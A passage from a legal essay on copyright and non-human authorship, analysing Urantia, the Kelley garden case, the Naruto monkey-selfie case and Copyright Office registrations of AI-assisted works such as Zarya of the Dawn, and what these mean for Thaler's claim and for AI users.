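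The best defence of Howell's reliance on *Urantia* comes from the ruling that Schroeder was reviewing. The trial judge, Urbom (1995), had also held that the book could have copyright, but for a different reason. He held that it was a literary work with some creativity in it, and that it was not "necessary that the authorship stem from human effort". He refused to say whether the book was a divine revelation because either answer would mean "trampling upon someone's religious faith".

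Urbom came closer than any of the other judges to saying what Thaler needed. The Ninth Circuit agreed with his conclusion on this point and could easily have adopted his reasoning, but Schroeder insisted on human creativity and looked for it in a thin record. The court probably believed that it could not rely on Urbom's reasoning. Howell was entitled to treat this as evidence of how judges understood authorship, though it would have been fairer to say that courts had looked for a human contribution whenever someone raised the issue.

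One sentence in the *Urantia* opinion gives Thaler only weak support. Schroeder wrote that "at the very least" an infringer must have copied something created by "another worldly entity", and a computer is a worldly entity too. But the sentence before it refers to human creativity, and she used the phrase to exclude divine beings.

### Questions to spirits and prompts to machines

The Contact Commission put questions to a source it did not control and published the answers. Someone who interviews a chatbot and turns the replies into a book does much the same, and has a good claim under *Urantia* to copyright in the book's structure. Rhee predicted in 1998 that if courts followed the decision strictly, copyright in computer-generated works would usually go to the user, whose instructions contribute to the structure of the result.

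She also gave an example where the analogy fails. A programmer had reduced the novelist Jacqueline Susann's style to about 6,000 rules, so a user of such a program might need only to type "compose" to get a novel. That user would have made none of the contributions that Schroeder credited to the Contact Commission. The same is true of a person who types one sentence into a current chatbot and publishes the resulting story.

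The Commission's questions also gave it no rights in the wording of any answer. *Urantia* is therefore compatible with the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone do not give users authorship of the output. The Office cited the case in its March 2023 guidance on AI as an example of human selection and arrangement. The decision helps AI users who assemble many outputs, but it offers little to someone who, like Allen, claims copyright in the content of a single output.

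A deeper difference between spirits and machines is that a court that rejects the supernatural account can always name the person who wrote the text down as its author. In the English case *Cummins v Bond* (1927), a medium claimed to have taken down a chronicle from a companion of the apostles, and the judge gave her the copyright because he was not prepared to award it to someone who was dead. A court in western Germany likewise ruled that Schucman, not Jesus, was the legal author of the *Course*, according to Softpedia's *Worldly Works Cannot Be Copyrighted to Jesus German Court Rules*.

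Opponents in Oklahoma eventually used this reasoning against the copyright in The Urantia Book itself, which the Urantia Foundation's *Foundation Wins Copyright Appeal* had announced in 1997 would last until 2030. They argued that the legal author was the patient, who had never passed on the right to renew. A jury found against the Foundation in 2001, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the result in 2003 in an order that does not bind other courts.

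With an AI system, a court has no such person to credit as the author. The system observably produces the words or the picture. Its programmers did not write the output, and the user may have written only a one-line prompt. The spirit cases were therefore easier for the claimants than Thaler's was for him, and they cannot show how a court would treat a work that truly had no human author.

The judges also differed in how they treated a claimant's own account of where a book came from. Schroeder let the Urantia Foundation promote its book as a revelation and still claim copyright as the successor of the humans who had arranged it. Sweet did not hold Schucman's belief in the Voice against the owners of the *Course*. Dawkins held the owners of Oliver's book to the claims made to its readers. His approach is the closest of the three to Howell's refusal to let Thaler revise what he had told the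 Copyright Office. Although Howell had a different legal reason, the limits of the administrative record, *Oliver* is a better precedent for that refusal than for the proposition she cited it for.

### Registering the arrangement of AI output

The Copyright Office has applied the doctrine to AI in several registrations. The best known covers *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the story and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The Office registered the comic in September 2022 and then learned from social media how Kashtanova had made it. In a letter of 21 February 2023, it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one.

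The new registration covers the text, which Kashtanova wrote without AI, and the selection and arrangement of the text and images, which the Office found creative enough to protect. The Office refused to register the individual images because it did not count Kashtanova's prompts as authorship. Kashtanova had also retouched some pictures, but the Office found a change to Zarya's lips too slight to protect. It left open whether more substantial edits could be protected.

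The result closely resembles *Urantia*. A publisher who reprints the whole comic infringes this copyright, but someone who prints one picture on a shirt does not, just as anyone could have quoted a single revelation. The Office was stricter about disclosure than Schroeder had been. Maaherra had accused the Urantia Foundation of hiding the celestial authors from the Office, and Schroeder answered that the copies the Foundation deposited described their own origin. Kashtanova's cover carried the word "Midjourney", but the Office said this had not been enough to tell it that an AI system had made the pictures.

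A 2024 registration comes closer to the facts of *Urantia*, because the words came from a machine. Elisa Shupe had used ChatGPT to produce a novel, *AI Machinations*. The Copyright Office first refused to register it, then registered her as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the AI-generated text. She can therefore object if someone copies the book as she put it together, but she has no copyright in a sentence that ChatGPT wrote and she left unchanged.

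In January 2025, the Copyright Office extended the doctrine to a single image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese." Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, began with a generated picture. About 35 times, he marked a small area, had the software fill it with something new and chose among the results. The Office refused his application at first, but it registered the image after he explained the process and supplied a time-lapse video. As with Shupe's novel, the registration covers only the selection and arrangement of AI-generated material.

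The arrangement of a comic is fairly easy to separate from its pictures, but deciding what goes where in a single picture is a large part of composing it, and resembles what Sarony did with Wilde's costume and draperies. Keirsey's registration therefore gives him something close to what Allen wants, at least against someone who copies the whole image. It would not stop anyone from taking one of the generated fragments, and a court could still decide that the Office was too generous. But unlike Thaler, who had told the Office of no choices of his own, Keirsey could show the choices he had made.

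## A garden and a monkey's photographs in Kelley and Naruto

Chapman Kelley could also show the choices he had made, but he lost *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Kelley was a painter known for landscapes and flowers enclosed in ellipses, and in 1976 he began planting such pictures outdoors. In 1984 the Park District let him plant "Wildflower Works" above an underground car park in Grant Park, in the centre of Chicago. Its two oval beds covered an acre and a half. He chose 48 to 60 native species and placed them to bloom in sequence, with the colours growing brighter towards the middle of each oval. Volunteers planted 200,000 to 300,000 seedlings under his direction.

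Kelley and the volunteers weeded, pruned and replanted for years, but the garden kept changing as some flowers crowded out their neighbours, others died, and birds and wind brought in new seeds. In 2004 the Park District cut the garden from about 66,000 square feet to under 30,000 and turned the ovals into rectangles. Kelley sued under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets artists object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation, and asked for $25 million. The Act covers only a few kinds of art, including paintings and sculptures, and only works that qualify for copyright.

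The trial judge accepted that the garden was both a painting and a sculpture but found it insufficiently original. Judge Diane Sykes, writing for the appeals court, doubted the classification and called the Park District's failure to contest it "an astonishing omission". She also rejected the finding on originality, because nobody claimed that Kelley had copied the garden and she thought the trial judge had confused originality with novelty. Kelley lost because, in Sykes's view, a living garden lacks the authorship and the "stable fixation" that copyright normally requires.

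On authorship, Sykes reasoned that a garden's colours, shapes, textures and scents originate in nature, and that natural forces account for most of its appearance at any moment. She acknowledged that a person decides the initial arrangement of the plants, but wrote that this "is not the kind of authorship required for copyright".

Fixation means that a work exists in a form stable enough for people to perceive it for more than a passing moment. Sykes asked whether a judge should compare an alleged copy with the newly planted garden or the garden in full bloom. A written planting plan would not have this problem, so its designer could have copyright in it. A mobile by Alexander Calder would not have it either, because the mobile is a stable object even though it moves in the air. She gave no opinion on Jeff Koons's "Puppy", a 43-foot metal frame covered in living flowers.

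### Whether Kelley needed a human author

*Kelley* was useful to Howell because it states that "Authors of copyrightable works must be human". Sykes based this on a treatise and the Copyright Office's 1984 manual, and added that works owing their form to the forces of nature cannot be copyrighted. The D.C. Circuit later treated the sentence as a direct holding.

Sykes's statement that authors must be human was probably dictum. Kelley was human, and nobody argued that the flowers or the weather were authors. Even if Sykes had believed that nature could be an author, Kelley would still have lost, because the artists' rights statute protects the author of a work and she had found that his own contribution was not authorship. The result depended on her second point, about where the garden's form came from, so *Kelley* is about how much of a work a person must determine.

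In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Howell quoted Sykes as finding that copyright in the garden would press too hard on the "basic principle[]" that authors must be human. Sykes had written "these basic principles" and went on to name authorship and fixation. Howell left out fixation. Thaler's picture was a stable image, so the fixation reasoning in *Kelley* could not be used against him.

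Scholars have criticized both halves of the court's reasoning. Kwall (2012), in *The Lessons of Living Gardens and Jewish Process Theology*, argues that the court was wrong to refuse protection on the grounds that a garden changes and is partly the product of non-human authorship. She draws on a strand of Jewish thought that treats creation as continuous, and observes that American copyright law has rarely addressed works designed to keep developing. *Shape shifters* contends that the court distorted the statutory definition of fixation, and that an unstated assumption that a garden cannot be a copyright "work" better explains the result.

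The objection about fixation is persuasive. Sykes conceded that people can perceive the planting material for more than a transitory period, which is most of what the definition requires.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Natural Causes*, focuses on authorship and argues that the court mistook the plants for the work and so undervalued Kelley's selection and arrangement. Natural forces may disturb an artist's authorship without defeating it. When discussing originality, Sykes accepted that an expressive arrangement of ellipses could qualify even though nobody can own an ellipse. She did not explain why an arrangement of flowers should be treated less favorably, except that flowers move and die. The facts give that reason some support, because the Park District altered the garden twenty years after Kelley first planted it, when much of his original arrangement had presumably gone. The reason would be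 weaker if someone had copied the garden in its first summer.

### The macaque's photographs

In 2011 a crested macaque on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi took several grinning self-portraits with a camera belonging to David Slater, a British wildlife photographer. Slater tried to have them removed from Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images. The foundation that runs it refused, arguing that a picture taken by an animal has no human author and so is in the public domain.

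In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater, his company and the publisher of a book containing the pictures, claiming that the macaque owned the copyright. It sued as the "next friend" of the animal, which it called Naruto. A next friend is someone who brings a case for a person unable to do so, such as a child. PETA alleged that Naruto had pushed the button on purpose and understood that this changed his reflection in the lens.

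In *Naruto v. Slater* (2016), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit with the plainest ruling on the subject: "Naruto is not an 'author' within the meaning of the Copyright Act." He relied on the reference to "human beings" in *Urantia* and on the Compendium, which by then listed a monkey's photograph among the things the Copyright Office would not register. The Office had added that example in December 2014, after Slater's dispute with Wikimedia became news, so it is poor evidence of an old rule. The 1984 edition, however, had already excluded material produced by animals.

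PETA appealed, but settled with Slater after a discouraging hearing in July 2017. He agreed to give 25 percent of future gross revenue from the photo to charities protecting the macaques and their habitat, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*. The parties asked the appeals court to drop the case and erase Orrick's ruling. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed the request. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae of CEI in Naruto v. Slater* argues that litigants who settle give up any claim to have the judgment against them erased. The court refused the request on 13 April 2018 and decided the appeal ten days later.

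Judge Carlos Bea explained some of the reasons in the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). The settlement did not include Naruto, and PETA appeared to be trying to prevent a precedent that would hurt its campaigns. Bea wrote that PETA had used the macaque as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

### Two kinds of standing

Bea thought PETA could not be Naruto's next friend because it had no special relationship with him and because Congress had never allowed next friends for animals. He did not think this took away Naruto's own standing, so he went on with the case. But Judge N. Randy Smith would have held that the court had no power to hear the case without a proper next friend, and he would have vacated Orrick's ruling too.

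The Ninth Circuit first considered whether Naruto had constitutional standing. The Constitution confines federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have an injury that a judgment could remedy. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer had sued over the Navy's sonar in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, and the same court had accepted that animals could meet this condition. Bea thought that decision was wrong and urged his colleagues to reconsider it, but he had to follow it. PETA had alleged that Naruto owned the photographs and was losing money from them. Judges take such allegations as true at this stage of a case, so they were enough to establish Naruto's constitutional standing.

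The claim failed for lack of statutory standing. *Cetacean Community* had also established that animals may sue under a statute only if Congress plainly says so, and the Copyright Act does not mention animals. Bea also cited the Act's inheritance provisions, which give certain rights to an author's "children", "whether legitimate or not", and to a "widow or widower". He wrote that these words "all imply humanity" and exclude animals, which do not marry or have heirs entitled to property.

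PETA replied that corporations may sue under the Act although it does not expressly authorise them. Bea answered that the Supreme Court treats corporations as persons and that human beings form and own them. Human beings also build and own AI systems, so his second reason distinguishes a corporation less clearly from Thaler's machine than from a macaque. Legal personhood still clearly distinguishes a corporation from the machine, since no court has treated software as a person.

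Howell acknowledged that *Naruto* was decided on standing, but she argued that the judges "nonetheless had to consider whom the Copyright Act was designed to protect" and had concluded that only humans had standing. Both statements overstate the decision. The judges did not have to consider whom the Act protects, because the rule from *Cetacean Community* was sufficient by itself and Bea introduced the family words as an additional reason. Bea also accepted that corporations can sue, so he did not limit standing to humans.

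The presumption against lawsuits by animals did not apply to Thaler, a human challenging a refusal to register a picture. The argument from "children" and "widow" carries over to his case, because those words describe an author's family and so bear on what an author is. Orrick's ruling would have supported Howell's decision better than the appeal she cited, because Orrick addressed authorship directly.

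### Slater's own claim to the pictures

Neither court decided whether Slater was the author. As the defendant, he needed only to show that the macaque could not sue him. He says the pictures exist because of his "ingenuity, setup and perseverance", according to *Monkey See, Monkey Do*, a note on the case by the law firm Banner Witcoff.

The facts are in dispute. According to Bea's opinion, Slater had left the camera unattended. Slater has said that he followed the troop for three days, put a camera with a wide-angle lens on a tripod, set the focus and flash for a close-up of a face, and held on to the tripod while the macaques played with a remote release. But a caption in his own book describes the macaque as "[p]osing to take its own photograph".

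If Slater's account is right, he has a good claim under *Burrow-Giles* because he chose the viewpoint, lens and light, while the macaque contributed its expression and the moment of exposure. Sarony was still the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, even though Wilde controlled his own expression. If a macaque picked up the camera on its own, Slater decided almost nothing about the picture, and owning the equipment would not make him its author. A spokesperson for Britain's Intellectual Property Office similarly said in 2014 that copyright in the United Kingdom would depend on whether the photographer had made a creative contribution, which was for a court to decide.

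AI users raise this question far more often than the one in *Naruto*, because they prepare something and a process they do not fully control completes it. A user who supplies a drawing and has software colour it resembles Slater with his tripod, because the composition is already settled. One who types "a grinning monkey" leaves the viewpoint, light and face to the software, and so is in a weaker position than Slater was by his own account. *Naruto* did not decide whether either kind of user is an author.

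### Gardeners and people who write prompts

*Kelley* comes closer to an answer, though one AI users won't welcome. Howell only had to rule on a work to which, on the record, no human had contributed. In *Kelley*, Sykes denied copyright to a man who had chosen every species, planned the colours and tended the garden for years, because nature had determined most of what visitors saw. If judges applied that reasoning to AI, someone who wrote one prompt and accepted the output would have no case, and even someone like Allen, who made hundreds of attempts, would struggle. The exception for written plans would not help much, because it suggests that copyright could protect a long and inventive prompt as a piece of writing but not the resulting picture.

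One could object that software, unlike a wildflower, is a tool built by people. Sykes stressed that seeds originate in nature, not in the gardener's mind. Engineers create image generators, and the D.C. Circuit emphasised that the statute treats machines as things people use. On this view, an AI system is a tool like Sarony's camera, and *Kelley* is irrelevant.

But the origin of a tool does not show who decided what a particular work looks like. The engineers who built the generator did not choose the picture it produced for someone else. The Copyright Office had long refused claims to patterns randomly produced by man-made machinery, such as those on pebbled linoleum, so the fact that people built the machine has never been enough for copyright.

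A better distinction is that software responds to instructions. Kelley could not tell a flower to grow taller or turn a deeper blue, so he could only replant and wait. A user of a current image system can request a particular change, look at the result and correct it, and the finished file then stays as it is. The more reliably a system carries out such requests, the less its user resembles a gardener. *Kelley* is therefore a poor comparison for a person who directs the process in detail, though a fair one for someone who starts it and accepts the result.

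Thaler had designed the system as well as run it, like a gardener who had invented the seeds, and he might have based an unusual argument for authorship on that. He could not make this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously.

### Who needs an incentive

Howell wrote that "[n]on-human actors need no incentivization with the promise of exclusive rights", and that copyright was therefore not designed to reach them. This is plainly true of a macaque, and even more clearly true of a flower or a present-day image generator. Naruto would not have taken more photographs for a share of the royalties, and Judge Smith remarked that nobody knows whether animals want to own copyrights.

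Unlike the plants and the monkey, the people involved had money at stake. Slater had paid to travel to Indonesia, and he said in 2014 that he had lost at least £10,000 because the pictures were freely available. Kelley spent between $80,000 and $152,000 on his first plants. Thaler's appeal raised the same concern for the people who build and use AI systems. If copyright exists to get more works made, the fact that a machine does not respond to incentives does not settle whether its owner should be rewarded.

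The D.C. Circuit answered that Thaler had not explained why the rule would lead to fewer original works. It added that copyright law rewards authors for the public's benefit, so an owner's loss is not by itself a reason to extend copyright. The judges accepted that future machines might respond to incentives, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, and thought Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines if they arrived.

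The work-for-hire rule gives Thaler's general point some support, since Congress evidently thought that investors matter, but the rule rewards them for works made by a person. An image generator can produce another picture for very little money, so the case for rewarding each output is weaker than the case for rewarding whoever built the system. That builder may already have copyright in the code. Howell's remark explains why nobody need offer copyright to a machine, but it leaves open whether the machine's owner needs encouragement. Even if he does, that need does not make him the author.
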